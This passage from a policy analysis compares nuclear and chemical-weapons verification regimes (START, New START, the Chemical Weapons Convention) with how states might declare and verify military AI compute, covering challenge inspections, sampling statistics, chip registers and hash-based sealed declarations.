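If only 40 chips are dummies, inspectors would need to check about 2,300 for the same chance. Yet 40 H100s are well above the MIRI draft's threshold of 16. Large numbers of chips are therefore manageable for an agreement concerned with big clusters, but a burden for one that tries to account for every server.

Turnover is harder to handle. The Minuteman III, which START listed as an existing American missile in 1991, is still in service. If a state had a million AI chips, replaced a quarter of them each year, and had to report each removal and installation separately, it would send 500,000 messages a year. That is more than 200 times the New START average for both countries together. Reporting in batches of 1,000 would cut this to 500. The six-monthly update would work less well, because a state could install and use a large new cluster between updates. START's rule about silos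 suggests making states report a data center when construction begins. Even a fast builder needs months to put up the building and connect the power.

START and New START also dealt mainly with missiles and bombers, which are large and hard to move unnoticed. Neither treaty covered every warhead. The United States and Russia each have roughly 4,000 warheads, of which about 1,700 are deployed on long-range weapons, according to Fox News. More than half of each arsenal was therefore outside New START's count, including warheads in storage and those for shorter-range weapons. Chips are more like warheads than missiles, because a government can keep them in an ordinary-looking building and move them by truck. The record is therefore less encouraging than it looks from the totals of inspections and notifications, because the two rivals declared the weapons that were easiest to find.

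Pomper, Moon and colleagues (2024) propose a system for tracking individual warheads in *Nuclear Verification's Holy Grail*. It would use cryptographic identifiers and the records that military depots already keep. A government could share some data as a hash, a short code that makes later changes to a record detectable without revealing its contents. The same technique could let a military commit to a list of chips and disclose individual entries only when challenged. Pomper and colleagues held a demonstration in 2022, but no treaty has used the system.

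Rough equality helped the nuclear treaties. Both sides accepted the same ceilings, and their totals from 2011 were close enough that neither government revealed an embarrassing weakness. China's position shows what happens without that balance. It has more than 600 warheads while the United States and Russia have over 5,000 each, counting retired ones, and it insists that they make large cuts before it accepts limits, according to Kang in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*. The United States almost certainly has far more AI compute than China, so an agreement on chips would start from a similar imbalance.

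Missile counts were a direct measure of what START and New START limited, because a long-range missile has essentially one purpose. Chips have many uses, so a count of them measures only what a state could do with them.

START had to cover some general-purpose equipment, because a heavy bomber can carry nuclear or conventional weapons. If one bomber of a type carried long-range nuclear cruise missiles, all bombers of that type counted as carrying them unless the other side could tell them apart. Under New START, the US Air Force held an exhibition to show the Russians that its B-1B bombers could no longer carry nuclear weapons, as Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. Converting a bomber takes physical work that an inspector can see, whereas changing a data center's use takes only different software. START's default of counting every bomber of a type would still support counting every capable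 chip, whatever its owner says it is for.

Satellites gave the nuclear treaties another advantage. The first American-Soviet limits on missiles, in 1972, relied entirely on national technical means, such as satellites, so by 1991 each side had been photographing the other's silos for decades. Handing over a silo's coordinates therefore revealed little, and the recipient ran little risk of being deceived because it could compare the list with its own pictures. START added rules where satellites were less reliable. For example, it required identifiers on mobile missiles and let each side ask the other to display mobile launchers in the open.

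Satellites can find a large data center but cannot count the chips inside, so military compute is more like mobile missiles than silos. Rivals would learn more from a declaration of compute than from one of silos, which makes it more valuable to them, but the declaring state would give up more secrecy. Rivals would also have less information to check the declaration against.

### Which of Baker's lessons still hold

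Baker, who later co-authored the RAND paper on verification, wrote the 2023 study mainly as a contractor for OpenAI's policy research team. He argued for "qualified optimism" that, with enough preparation, verifying rules on large-scale AI training would be no harder than tasks states had already managed in nuclear arms control. This preparation would mean developing secure, affordable ways to check chips without exposing secrets, and setting up a limited initial system that governments could expand later.

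He argues that even a false declaration can help. If a government reports only a national total, a rival would need to know about most of its sites to prove the total false. If it reports a number for each site, one inspection can expose a lie. This argument doesn't depend on the objects being missiles, so it applies fully to data centers.

Baker also argues that states could accept disclosing the locations of their data centers, because the superpowers disclosed their nuclear bases. But those disclosures mostly confirmed what satellites had shown, so the argument holds for large sites that foreign analysts have already found and is less convincing for a military data center that looks like a warehouse.

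Baker's case on cost has become stronger. The IAEA's verification budget for 2022 was about $150 million. Even if inspecting AI chips cost 20 times as much, the $3 billion bill would be about 1 percent of the $300 billion that American companies expected to spend on AI infrastructure in 2025. The total is uncertain because Baker's estimates predate most of that spending and exclude the cost of designing secure chips, but cost still seems unlikely to prevent an agreement.

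An AI agreement would still need methods that protect secrets. A soft cover was enough for warheads because inspectors only had to count them. A similar precaution might be enough for AI chips if the agreement only requires a count. Checking what the chips have been used for is much harder, and Baker acknowledges that nuclear arms control offers no obvious model for it.

He finds no known major failure in the strongest verification systems, including those of START and New START. But he notes that neither side is widely thought to have tried the most serious kind of cheating, keeping far more weapons than the treaties allowed. The systems may have deterred it, or the two governments may not have wanted the extra missiles. A government that believed a secret training run could put it decisively ahead would have a stronger motive to cheat than either side had under START.

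Baker's advice to begin with a limited system fits the nuclear history well. Washington and Moscow relied on satellites in 1972, accepted inspections for intermediate-range missiles in 1987, and extended them to long-range missiles in 1991. But adding inspections took 15 years, and an AI agreement that moved at the same pace would still rely on satellites several generations of chips later.

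## What chemical-weapons declarations show

Washington and Moscow sent their missile lists only to each other. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) requires governments to report secret military holdings to an international body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which shares the reports with the other members. The convention took effect in 1997 and had 193 parties in December 2025, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).

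Eight countries have declared chemical weapons stockpiles: Albania, India, Iraq, Libya, Russia, South Korea, Syria and the United States. India had denied having chemical weapons before declaring about 1,000 tonnes in 1997. South Korea has never publicly acknowledged its stockpile, and OPCW documents refer to the country only as "a State Party". So governments will sometimes report a closely guarded military secret to an international body, though all eight were reporting weapons they had promised to destroy.

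### What Article III requires

Under *Article III* of the Chemical Weapons Convention, a government must declare whether it has chemical weapons within 30 days of the convention taking effect for that country. If it has them, it must give their precise location, the total quantity and a detailed inventory. The Verification Annex requires the coordinates of each storage site, a diagram showing the bunkers, and a list of the chemicals and munitions inside.

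The declaration also covers production plants the country has had at any time since January 1, 1946, and laboratories and test sites that it has used mainly to develop chemical weapons. The government must report any weapons or production equipment it has sent abroad or received since that date, and include a plan for destroying what it still has.

These historical questions help inspectors check the current stock. If a country reports that it made 500 tonnes of an agent, used 100 and has 300 left, inspectors can ask about the other 100. Inspectors under a compute agreement could likewise compare the number of chips bought with the numbers scrapped and still in service. A defense ministry probably has better records of its chip purchases than an army has of shells it filled in the 1980s. The convention leaves a gap in the history, because a government need not declare weapons that it buried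 on its territory before 1977 and left there, or dumped at sea before 1985.

Article III of the Chemical Weapons Convention requires each member state to declare chemical weapons in "any place under its jurisdiction or control", including military sites. Exempting armed forces would have defeated the purpose, since they owned nearly all the weapons. The convention also forbids reservations to its articles, so a government cannot join and exclude its bases.

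Inspectors compare a country's declaration with the weapons in its bunkers and watch the country destroy them. The original deadline for destruction was 2007. Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in 2023, but inspectors had access to their declared stocks in the meantime.

### Chemicals that governments may keep

Many dangerous chemicals have ordinary uses. Phosgene killed tens of thousands of soldiers in the First World War, and factories now use it to make plastics. The convention therefore defines a chemical weapon largely by purpose. A toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted use, such as industry, medicine or protection against chemical attack, and holds no more than that use requires.

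Article VI deals with chemicals that have permitted uses. It requires governments to declare plants that handle chemicals on three lists, called schedules, and some plants that make unlisted chemicals. The thresholds below are yearly amounts for one site.

| Chemicals | Example | Declaration | Routine inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, mustard agent | Any amount for defensive work; above 100 grams for medicine or other research | All declared sites |
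| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, for inks or mustard agent | Above 1 tonne (1 or 100 kilograms for a few more toxic chemicals) | Above ten times the declaration threshold |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene | Above 30 tonnes | Above 200 tonnes |
| Other organic chemicals | Many industrial products | Above 200 tonnes, or 30 if they contain phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | Above 200 tonnes |

For scheduled chemicals, governments report each year on the plants' past and expected activities. They can give the output of Schedule 3 plants in ranges, such as 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes, and could report national compute totals on a form in the same way.

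Most declared industrial sites are eligible for inspection, according to guidance from DESNZ, the British energy ministry. Before the pandemic, the OPCW carried out about 240 industry inspections a year, or about one for every twenty of the roughly 5,000 eligible sites. The plant's managers can brief the inspectors for up to three hours. The inspectors then have a right to "unimpeded access to the plant site", within the limits of their mandate, according to India's CWC National Authority.

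These rules also cover armed forces, mainly through Schedule 1. An army needs small amounts of nerve agent to test gas masks and antidotes, so the convention lets each country keep up to one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals for all permitted purposes. Most production must take place at a single small facility, which the government declares and the OPCW inspects. The American facility is an Army laboratory at Edgewood, Maryland, and the British one is at the defense laboratory at Porton Down. Both governments have declared a sensitive military site and admitted international inspectors while continuing to use the site.

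### Who can read a declaration

The OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* applies to civil and military sites alike. A government can mark anything it submits as confidential, and OPCW staff may see such material only if their work requires it. Staff sign secrecy agreements that cover their employment and the five years after it, and they can lose their legal immunity over a serious breach. A government gets at least 30 days' notice before the OPCW clears a new employee to read confidential information about its territory. Plans and photographs that inspectors need only at one site can be kept locked up there.

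The same annex requires the OPCW to give the declarations routinely to other parties, so that they can judge whether a country is complying. Those parties must protect the information, but a rival government that belongs to the convention still receives it. Calling a country "a State Party" doesn't always hide its identity from the public, since anyone who follows the subject knows which country it is. If an employee leaks a secret, the OPCW is not liable for the damage.

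The OPCW's handbook for preparing declarations grades information by how much harm its disclosure could do and how much advantage it could give someone else. A list of military data centers would rank high on both. A compute agreement with 193 members would probably have to share such a list much more narrowly than the OPCW shares its declarations, perhaps only among countries that have declared comparable sites.

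### How a challenge inspection would work

A government that suspects another of hiding weapons can demand a challenge inspection. *Article IX*, as published on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, allows the inspection at "any facility or location" in the other country, declared or not. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop it only if three-quarters of all its members vote against it within 12 hours, and neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in the decision. The MIRI draft, by contrast, requires a consensus to start a challenge inspection.

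The same website's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* reproduces the timetable.

| Hours before or after inspectors enter the country | Latest time for each step |
|---|---|
| 12 before | The OPCW tells the government which site they will visit |
| 12 after | The government starts recording the vehicles that leave the site |
| 24 after | The government accepts the requested boundary or proposes another |
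| 36 after | The inspectors reach the site |
| 108 after | The inspectors get access inside the boundary |

The long wait before the last step allows up to 72 hours of negotiation at the site about where the boundary should be. During that time, inspectors can watch the exits and take air and soil samples just outside. The inspection can then last up to 84 hours, or longer if the host agrees.

A government could therefore have 120 hours between learning which site inspectors want to see and letting them in. When the notice arrived, operators with 10,000 H100s could start a 28-hour training run that exceeded the MIRI draft's cap, then copy the finished model elsewhere and erase the logs more than three days before inspectors entered. Evidence is much harder to remove from a chemical site, because nerve agents leave breakdown products that laboratories can detect years later.

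Hiding the hardware would be harder than hiding the run. Inspectors may check trucks leaving the site, but not people or their private cars. A person can carry an H100 in a bag, so staff might remove a few dozen chips. They could hardly remove 10,000, and they would have to explain the empty racks and oversized cooling equipment.

Managed access, meaning negotiated limits on what inspectors may see, applies during the visit. The host can remove papers, cover equipment, switch off displays, or let inspectors enter only a certain number of buildings, which they choose at random. It can limit chemical tests to showing whether a banned substance is present, so that they don't reveal what else is in the sample. In exceptional cases it can admit only one inspector to a room. In return, the host must make "every reasonable effort" to show that whatever it has hidden has nothing to do with chemical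 weapons, for example by lifting part of a cover.

These rules transfer to a data center with one change. The annex lets a host cover "computer or electronic systems" because inspectors looking for nerve agent don't need to see them. Inspectors at a data center would be there to count the computers, so the host would have to leave the chips visible.

### Why nobody has requested one

No government requested a challenge inspection between 1997 and July 2025, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat’s Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). The OPCW (2025) also told its Executive Council that its secretariat "cannot initiate any investigation", even when someone has credibly alleged an attack.

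The rules suggest some reasons for the silence. The accuser must give the information behind its suspicion, which could expose a spy or a satellite's abilities. If inspectors find nothing, the accused can claim that they have cleared it. The Executive Council then considers whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection, and can consider making it pay for the inspection. The accused can also demand an inspection in return. Even a government confident of its evidence may doubt that inspectors will still find it five days later.

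Governments have also used less confrontational methods. The OPCW has run special missions in Syria, Germany, Iraq, Malaysia, Ukraine and the United Kingdom after alleged uses of chemicals as weapons. Several of these countries wanted help identifying the substance used in a poisoning on their territory, so the missions could gather strong evidence about an attack without searching the places where the suspected attacker might have made the poison. A secret AI training run does not leave this kind of evidence in another country.

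*Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019), a law article, argues that the United States and its allies should have requested a challenge inspection in April 2018 instead of bombing Syria. The suggestion is reasonable, but the bombing followed a chemical attack, and an inspection would have been a slower and less visible response.

The long disuse of challenge inspections has also left some parties unprepared for one. By May 2025, 51 parties had not told the OPCW where an inspection team could enter the country, and 107 had not given it radio frequencies to use. The American law that implements the convention also lets the president refuse an inspection on national-security grounds. The possibility of a challenge inspection may still have deterred some cheating, but the record of incomplete declarations suggests that it did not deter all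 of it.

### How omissions came to light

The destruction of declared chemical weapons stockpiles ended in 2023, according to SIPRI. *OPCW missions and resilience*, published by Ouvry, a maker of protective equipment, puts the total at over 72,000 tonnes. Most of it belonged to Russia and the United States. But at least three of the eight states that declared stockpiles did so late or incompletely, and several governments suspect that Russia did too.

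Albania seems to have left a stockpile undeclared by mistake. Around the end of 2002, officials found about 16 tonnes of chemical agent, mostly mustard, in neglected bunkers in the mountains near Tirana. The communist government had acquired it in the 1970s, and its successors apparently didn't know it was there. No inspector or foreign government had exposed the omission when Albania reported the find in 2003, nearly six years after the convention took effect. In 2007 Albania became the first country to finish destroying its declared stock.

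Libya probably left weapons out of its declaration deliberately. Muammar Gaddafi's government joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2004 and declared about 25 tonnes of mustard agent. After rebels overthrew him in 2011, the new authorities reported a further, smaller amount of mustard agent and several hundred munitions that his government had not declared. These weapons had gone undeclared for more than seven years, while Libya was regarded as a model of voluntary disarmament.

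Syria is the most serious proven case of an inaccurate declaration. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 to avert air strikes after a chemical attack near Damascus (AP, 2026). It declared 26 locations with 46 facilities (OPCW, 2025) and about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries helped remove and destroy. OPCW staff soon found inconsistencies in the declaration and began questioning Syrian officials about them in 2014. Syria amended the declaration more than a dozen times but did not resolve the main inconsistencies.

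In 2017, Syrian forces attacked the town of Ltamenah with sarin. al-bab's *Syria escalates non-cooperation over chemical weapons* (2021) concluded that the government had either hidden some sarin in 2013 or started making it again. OPCW members suspended Syria's voting rights in April 2021. Syria still refused to give one of the inspectors a visa, and the OPCW would not send the team without that inspector, according to the Daily Times' *Pressure mounts on Syria, Russia over chemical weapons*.

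OPCW teams found the hidden weapons themselves only after Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) reported in May that more than 100 undeclared locations might have been involved in the program. OPCW teams had visited over 20 sites since March 2025 and had just found dozens of bombs and rockets at several undeclared ones. Syria's mission to the OPCW reported 54 aerial bombs like those used at Ltamenah and 25 surface-to-surface munitions like those used near Damascus in 2013, according to Arab 48 (2026).

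Insiders and archives have been essential to the search. According to the OPCW (2026), Assad's former weapons experts told it about one site in August 2025, but the danger of traveling there delayed a visit until 2026. Even with a cooperative government, 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared from a reported location near Aleppo, and the Syrian army opened an investigation. By late November, Syria had handed over more than 100,000 pages of documents, as Asharq Al-Awsat (2026) reports, and inspectors had recently found more equipment that Assad's program had probably used. *The Restoration of Syria’s Institutional Rights* (Abdulghany, 2026) describes the Executive Council's decision in July to restore the country's rights. In August, Syria destroyed 42 bombs, the first such destruction since 2014, according to Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026).

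OPCW staff thus took about a year to see that something was wrong with the declaration, and more than 12 years to find these weapons. Their early doubts did not prevent the attack on Ltamenah, but they did mean that Syria had to answer questions about specific figures and sites, and its failure to do so helped justify the loss of its vote.

Governments still dispute whether Russia's declaration was complete. Russia declared about 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons, the world's largest stock, and finished destroying it in September 2017. Less than six months later, someone poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in Salisbury, England, with a nerve agent from the Novichok group, which Soviet chemists had developed in secret. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence, and Western governments believe Russia kept an undeclared program. Russia denies both claims. If the Western governments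 are right, the omission had lasted about 20 years and came to light only because someone used the weapon abroad.

The accusations have since multiplied. The UK government's *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* refers to Russia's "habitual use of prohibited chemicals". OPCW teams have found a riot control agent, which the convention bans in warfare, in samples from the front in Ukraine. FDD, a hawkish Washington think tank, calls this a Russian violation (FDD, 2025), but the teams had no mandate to determine who had used the agent. A misused riot control agent is also weaker evidence of a false declaration than a secret nerve agent would be.

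The cases suggest that a government determined to hide part of its stock can do so for as long as it stays in power. They also show that an incomplete declaration can remove most of the danger. Syria gave up about 1,300 tonnes and kept a much smaller arsenal. It still killed people with what it kept, but could no longer carry out attacks on the original scale.

The same proportion would be less reassuring for AI. Suppose a country had a million H100s and declared all but 5 percent. The hidden 50,000, linked together, could perform 10^24 operations in under six hours. Finding them after 12 years would also be too late, because the chips would be obsolete and the government would have had years to use the models trained on them.

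### Weapons to destroy, computers to keep

Most governments that declared chemical stockpiles had lost interest in them or were under heavy pressure to give them up. In 1985, 12 years before the convention took effect, Congress ordered the US Army to destroy most of its stock. Albania and Iraq declared weapons left by earlier regimes. Libya wanted to escape isolation, and Syria feared air strikes. These declarations are weak evidence that a government would report data centers its armed forces expect to depend on for decades.

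The promise to destroy the weapons also made secrecy less valuable, because a stockpile's location is useful to an enemy only until the owner destroys the stockpile. A list of data centers remains useful to an attacker for as long as they operate. Destruction also makes violations easier to recognize. Once a country has declared that it has no chemical weapons left, a soldier who finds a sarin bomb there knows that something is wrong. A soldier who finds a rack of AI chips would have to check the register to see whether the country had declared it.

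Article VI is a better model because it lets owners keep what they declare. It ranks items by danger, sets a minimum size, requires updates and provides for routine inspections that don't require an accusation. These inspections look especially valuable because no state has ever requested a challenge inspection. If inspectors visited military data centers routinely, a visit would not imply that a state was suspected of cheating.

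The model would work less well for military computing, though. Converting a pesticide plant to make nerve agent takes time and special equipment, and may leave traces, whereas converting a data center to military use takes only different software. The schedules have also left out some weapons. A Soviet chemist revealed the Novichok program in 1992, but the parties did not agree to list the agents until 2019. Chlorine, which Syrian forces dropped on towns, is not on any schedule because it is too common in industry. The treaty always banned the use of both substances as weapons, but their absence from the schedules kept them out of the yearly declarations. A list of AI chips would have the same problem whenever a manufacturer introduced a new design or someone found a way to train models on ordinary hardware.

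A compute agreement would also need to set its thresholds carefully. For Schedule 2 chemicals, the inspection threshold is ten times the declaration threshold. If a compute agreement required declarations above 1,000 H100-equivalents and inspections above 10,000, a military site with 9,000 would never receive a routine inspection. That site could exceed a cap of 10^24 operations in about 31 hours. It would need about 130 days to exceed a cap of 10^26, so under that cap inspectors could reasonably concentrate on larger sites.

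For armed forces, the closest precedent is the small part of Article VI that covers military laboratories such as Edgewood and Porton Down. These sites are secretive but have a lawful purpose, and their governments declare them, accept a limit on how much they can hold and admit inspectors regularly. However, the limit is one tonne for a whole country, and the work is defensive, so a rival gains little by knowing about it. A government could reasonably accept those terms for a laboratory that tests gas masks but refuse them for the computers that run its intelligence analysis.

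## Totals, site lists or serial numbers

A government that would never let foreign inspectors near its intelligence computers might still report how many chips they contain. The level of detail determines how much the report reveals and how much of it others can check. An aggregate declaration gives only a national total, a facility-level declaration lists each site with its location and capacity, and a serialized declaration lists every chip or server by a unique identifier.

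A hypothetical state has 60,000 H100-equivalents: 40,000 at a national laboratory it has publicly announced, 15,000 at an intelligence site it has never acknowledged, and 5,000 reserved under contract in a company's cloud data center. If all of these are H100s and the state replaces a quarter of them in a year with chips twice as fast, it removes 15,000 old chips and installs 7,500 new ones, and its capacity stays at 60,000 H100-equivalents.

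| Declaration | What the state submits | What it must change that year |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregate | One figure: 60,000 | Nothing |
| Facility-level | Three addresses, with 40,000, 15,000 and 5,000 | Nothing, if each site replaces its own chips |
| Serialized | 60,000 entries | 22,500 entries |

### A national total

At the speeds the MIRI draft assumes, 60,000 H100s could perform 10^26 operations in just under 20 days. A rival can therefore use the total to estimate how large a training run the state could do, and can compare yearly totals to see how fast the state's compute is growing. The rival doesn't learn where any of the chips are.

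A total can still reveal the size of a secret site if a rival knows the size of the others. The laboratory is public, and a contract notice might reveal the cloud lease. Subtracting their 45,000 chips from the total of 60,000 would then give the exact size of the intelligence site. A state with ten secret sites would reveal much less by publishing its total than a state with one.

Inspectors have no site to visit, so a false total is hard to disprove. Suppose the state leaves out the intelligence site and declares 45,000. The laboratory uses about 56 megawatts, which could power 40,000 H100s or more efficient chips with twice their capacity, so satellite pictures would not show whether the total is false. Overstating is even safer, because if the state declares 70,000, nobody can prove that 10,000 of them don't exist, and it can buy the missing chips later without changing its figure.

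### A site list

The state gives up the most secrecy when it moves from declaring a total to declaring a site list. The rival then learns the address of the intelligence site, the site's share of the state's AI compute (a quarter), and which company's building the government depends on. If the entry for the intelligence site rises to 25,000 the next year, the rival also learns which part of the government is expanding.

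Inspectors could now expose a false figure by visiting the site it describes. They would have more trouble with the cloud data center. Counting the chips in the building wouldn't show which 5,000 the state has reserved, so they would need to see the contract.

Counting can also fail when inspectors visit sites on different days. Suppose the state declared 60,000 chips but has 65,000, with the extra 5,000 in 625 servers of eight chips each. The state moves the extra servers from the laboratory to the intelligence site before inspectors reach the laboratory, then moves them back before inspectors reach the intelligence site. Both counts match the declaration. Inspectors could prevent this by visiting both sites at once, or the agreement could require serial numbers.

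### A serialized list

If a declaration lists serial numbers, inspectors can pick one and ask to see that chip. Manufacturers often burn the serial number into the chip, where inspectors can read it physically and electronically. Shavit (2023) explains in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* that a match would show that the owner still has the chip and hasn't secretly resold it. An operator who didn't want inspectors in the building could remove any components that store data and send the chip to a neutral site.

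Moving the extra 5,000 chips between sites would no longer hide them, because they would have no entry at either site. START's identifiers on mobile missiles guarded against a similar trick.

A serialized list shows a rival the model of every chip, and probably its age. From this, the rival could work out when the state will need new hardware and which known security flaws its chips have. The list could also expose suppliers. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, smugglers often send restricted chips to China through shell companies in countries such as Malaysia, sometimes 10,000 at a time. A government that had bought such chips would hesitate to give Washington their serial numbers, because the manufacturer's sales records might link them to the shell company. For a state with no such suppliers to hide, though, serial numbers reveal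 fairly little beyond what the site list already does.

Keeping the list up to date looks manageable too. Data-center operators probably already keep an inventory of such expensive chips, and Shavit considers them well suited to reporting transfers. Leased chips are harder to list, because a cloud provider may give the state whichever servers are free, and the 5,000 reserved chips could be different ones each week. The state would have to pay for 625 fixed servers, or the company would have to list every chip in the building.

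### How many chips to check

Inspectors can sample the 60,000 entries, as nuclear inspectors sample containers. If f is the share of entries that are false, n randomly chosen entries are all true with probability (1 − f)^n. The chance of finding at least one false entry is therefore:

1 − (1 − f)^n

Suppose the state has moved 3,000 chips to an undeclared site but still lists them at their old addresses, so that f, the share of false entries, is 0.05. If inspectors check 59 entries at random, their chance of finding at least one missing chip is 1 − 0.95^59, or about 95 percent.

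| Share of entries that are false | False entries among 60,000 | Checks for a 95% chance | Checks for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6,000 | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 3,000 | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 600 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 60 | 2,995 | 4,603 |

The length of the list hardly matters, so 59 checks would work equally well on a list of six million entries if 5 percent of them were false. Baker uses the same formula, solved for n, and notes that it slightly overstates the number of checks needed because it allows for checking the same chip twice.

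The formula assumes that inspectors choose from the whole list, so on average about 15 of the 59 checks would fall on the intelligence site. If the state kept inspectors out of that site and let them sample only the other 45,000 chips, it could put all 3,000 false entries at the site and never be caught. If inspectors had access, they would need only 14 checks at the site for a 95 percent chance of finding a false entry, since a fifth of its entries would be false. Exempting the most secret site from sampling therefore removes much more than a quarter of an agreement's protection, even if the site holds only a quarter of the chips.

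The state also must not have time to bring a missing chip back. Baker suggests requiring sites to keep each chip for a minimum period after receiving it, so that an operator can't repeatedly claim that the chosen chip has just been moved.

Some of an honest state's entries will be out of date because technicians replace failed chips every week. If 1 percent of the entries are wrong, 59 checks have about a 45 percent chance of finding at least one error. Inspectors could overlook a single missing chip, but their chance of catching the state that moved 3,000 would then fall to about 80 percent. They would need 93 checks to raise it back to 95 percent. That is still a modest number, so a sensible agreement would allow for some errors and require more checks.

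### Chips missing from the list

Suppose the state has 80,000 chips and lists only 60,000 of them, all accurately. No entry is false, so f is zero and the formula gives a zero chance of detection. Inspectors could examine every listed chip without learning that another 20,000 exist.

Baker also proposes the reverse check, in which inspectors choose chips in the server rooms and look up their identifiers on the list. If the missing 20,000 chips were in the laboratory with the 40,000 listed there, a third of the chips in the building would be unlisted, and eight random checks would have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one. He would also have inspectors compare the building with its declared layout to look for secret rooms, and watch the exits to stop anyone carrying chips out during the visit.

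If the 20,000 chips are at an undeclared site, someone has to discover the site or know from another source how many chips the state has acquired.

### Chip registers

A register that follows chips from the factory could be used to check a state's declaration. In Shavit's version, an international group of governments would monitor the production lines. As of 2023, fewer than two dozen plants worldwide could make chips advanced enough for efficient AI training. If a chip disappeared on its way to the buyer, the last company to hold it would be responsible. After delivery, the register would link the chip's identifier to its owner and record any later sale or damage. If the register showed that the state's agencies had received 80,000 chips but their declaration listed 60,000, the other parties could ask about the remaining 20,000.

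Baker's version would also register the machines that make the chips. Data-center chips would be allowed only in factories, data centers, and storage or destruction facilities, or in transit between them for a limited time. A rack of chips in an ordinary army warehouse would therefore be a violation in itself.

Inspecting such a register would take a lot of work but is probably possible. Shavit assumed a world with 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and wanted a 90 percent chance of catching a training run of about 10^25 operations within a month of its end. Inspectors would have to examine about 232,000 chips a year, including records of what they had run. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would take 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. The estimate depends heavily on the size of the run, and a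 cap of 10^24 operations would require far more inspections.

No international register of this kind exists in 2026. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates one as highly feasible in under a year, but reports that there was no known central tracking of the millions of chips already in use. Governments would have to find those chips through owners' reports, sales records and intelligence. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) likewise classes chip registers as "near-term", meaning that they need engineering work but no new science.

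The United States has come closest to building one, though for a different purpose. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in May 2025, is meant to stop smugglers from taking American AI chips to China. It would require a way to verify where exported chips are and oblige manufacturers to report credible signs of diversion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. Companies could verify locations through site inspections, sworn statements or signals from the chips themselves, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026).

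The signal method measures how long a chip takes to answer a message from a server at a known location. The chip answers with a coded proof of its identity. Light travels 600 kilometers in two thousandths of a second, so if a server in Singapore gets the answer within that time of sending its message, the chip can't be more than 300 kilometers away. An answer from a chip in Beijing would take at least 30 thousandths of a second. Ansari cites an estimate that a worldwide network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. However, someone who extracted the secret key that the chip uses to prove its identity could put the key in another device near the server and take the chip anywhere.

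In March 2026, the semiconductor industry's trade association called the bill's requirements untested and possibly unworkable. But Bill Foster, a congressman sponsoring the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could comply. They put nothing in writing, and Infobae notes that Nvidia has not confirmed his account. In early December, congressional leaders agreed to include the bill in the annual defense package, according to Eastland's sources in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress still had to pass the package.

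Nvidia itself has meanwhile begun to require tracking. Its Fleet Intelligence software was at first an optional tool for customers to monitor their own chips. On November 30, the company said that some AI cloud providers outside the United States would have to use it to verify their chips' identity and location for audits by the US Commerce Department, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. The software covers more than 100,000 chips, less than twice the number the invented state owns.

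This would do little to verify military declarations. The tracking applies to chips outside the United States, so it wouldn't help China count the Pentagon's. Many classified computers have no connection to outside networks and could not respond to a server's message. Rival governments are also unlikely to trust an American company's software in their defense ministries. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reports that China's cybersecurity regulator has questioned Nvidia about whether location features could serve as a back door into its systems, which Nvidia denies. The useful parts for state compute are the identifiers and sales records, which inspectors could use without connecting anything to a network.

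### Ranges and delayed release

A state can also keep a site list but give ranges instead of exact counts for some sites. It might declare exactly 40,000 chips at the laboratory, between 10,000 and 20,000 at the intelligence site and fewer than 10,000 in the cloud. Inspectors could still expose a lie if they counted 25,000 at the intelligence site, and routine repairs would not make the entry false. The state would have to withhold its exact total, because the rival could use it to narrow the ranges by subtraction.

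The drawback of ranges this wide is that the state could add 5,000 chips at the intelligence site without changing its entry. Those chips alone could reach the MIRI draft's cap of 10^24 operations in a little over two days, so the ranges would be reckless under that cap. The ranges would be fairly harmless under a cap of 10^26, which the chips would need about 234 days to reach.

Delaying a declaration would hide an expansion while it was under way, but it would not protect the location of a sensitive site. If the state reported everything six months late, the rival would hear of a new cluster long after the cluster could have finished a 20-day training run. The address of the intelligence site would be just as useful to an attacker six months later. Delay makes more sense for the public version of a declaration, as under START, when the other government already has the data.

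A state that declares late could also wait to see what its rival discovered, then write a list that matched. Cryptography would let the state fix the contents of its list now and disclose them later.

### Sealed declarations

In a sealed declaration, the state deposits a code that commits it to a complete list, then opens only the entries that inspectors choose. With the invented state's 60,000 chips, it could work like this:

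1. The state writes an entry for each chip, with its serial number, model and site. It puts the entries in random order and numbers them from 1 to 60,000.
2. It adds a different long random number to each entry and keeps all of these secret. It then runs each entry, with its random number, through a hash function. The resulting short code hides the entry but would expose any later change to it.
3. It joins the codes in pairs and hashes each pair, then does the same with the results. After 16 rounds, a single code remains, which the state gives to the other parties. Cryptographers call this structure a Merkle tree.
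4. Months later, inspectors choose 59 numbers at random.
5. For each number, the state hands over the entry, its random number and the 16 other codes needed to recalculate the final one. If the result matches the code it deposited, the entry was on the original list and nobody has changed it.
6. The inspectors ask to see the 59 chips.

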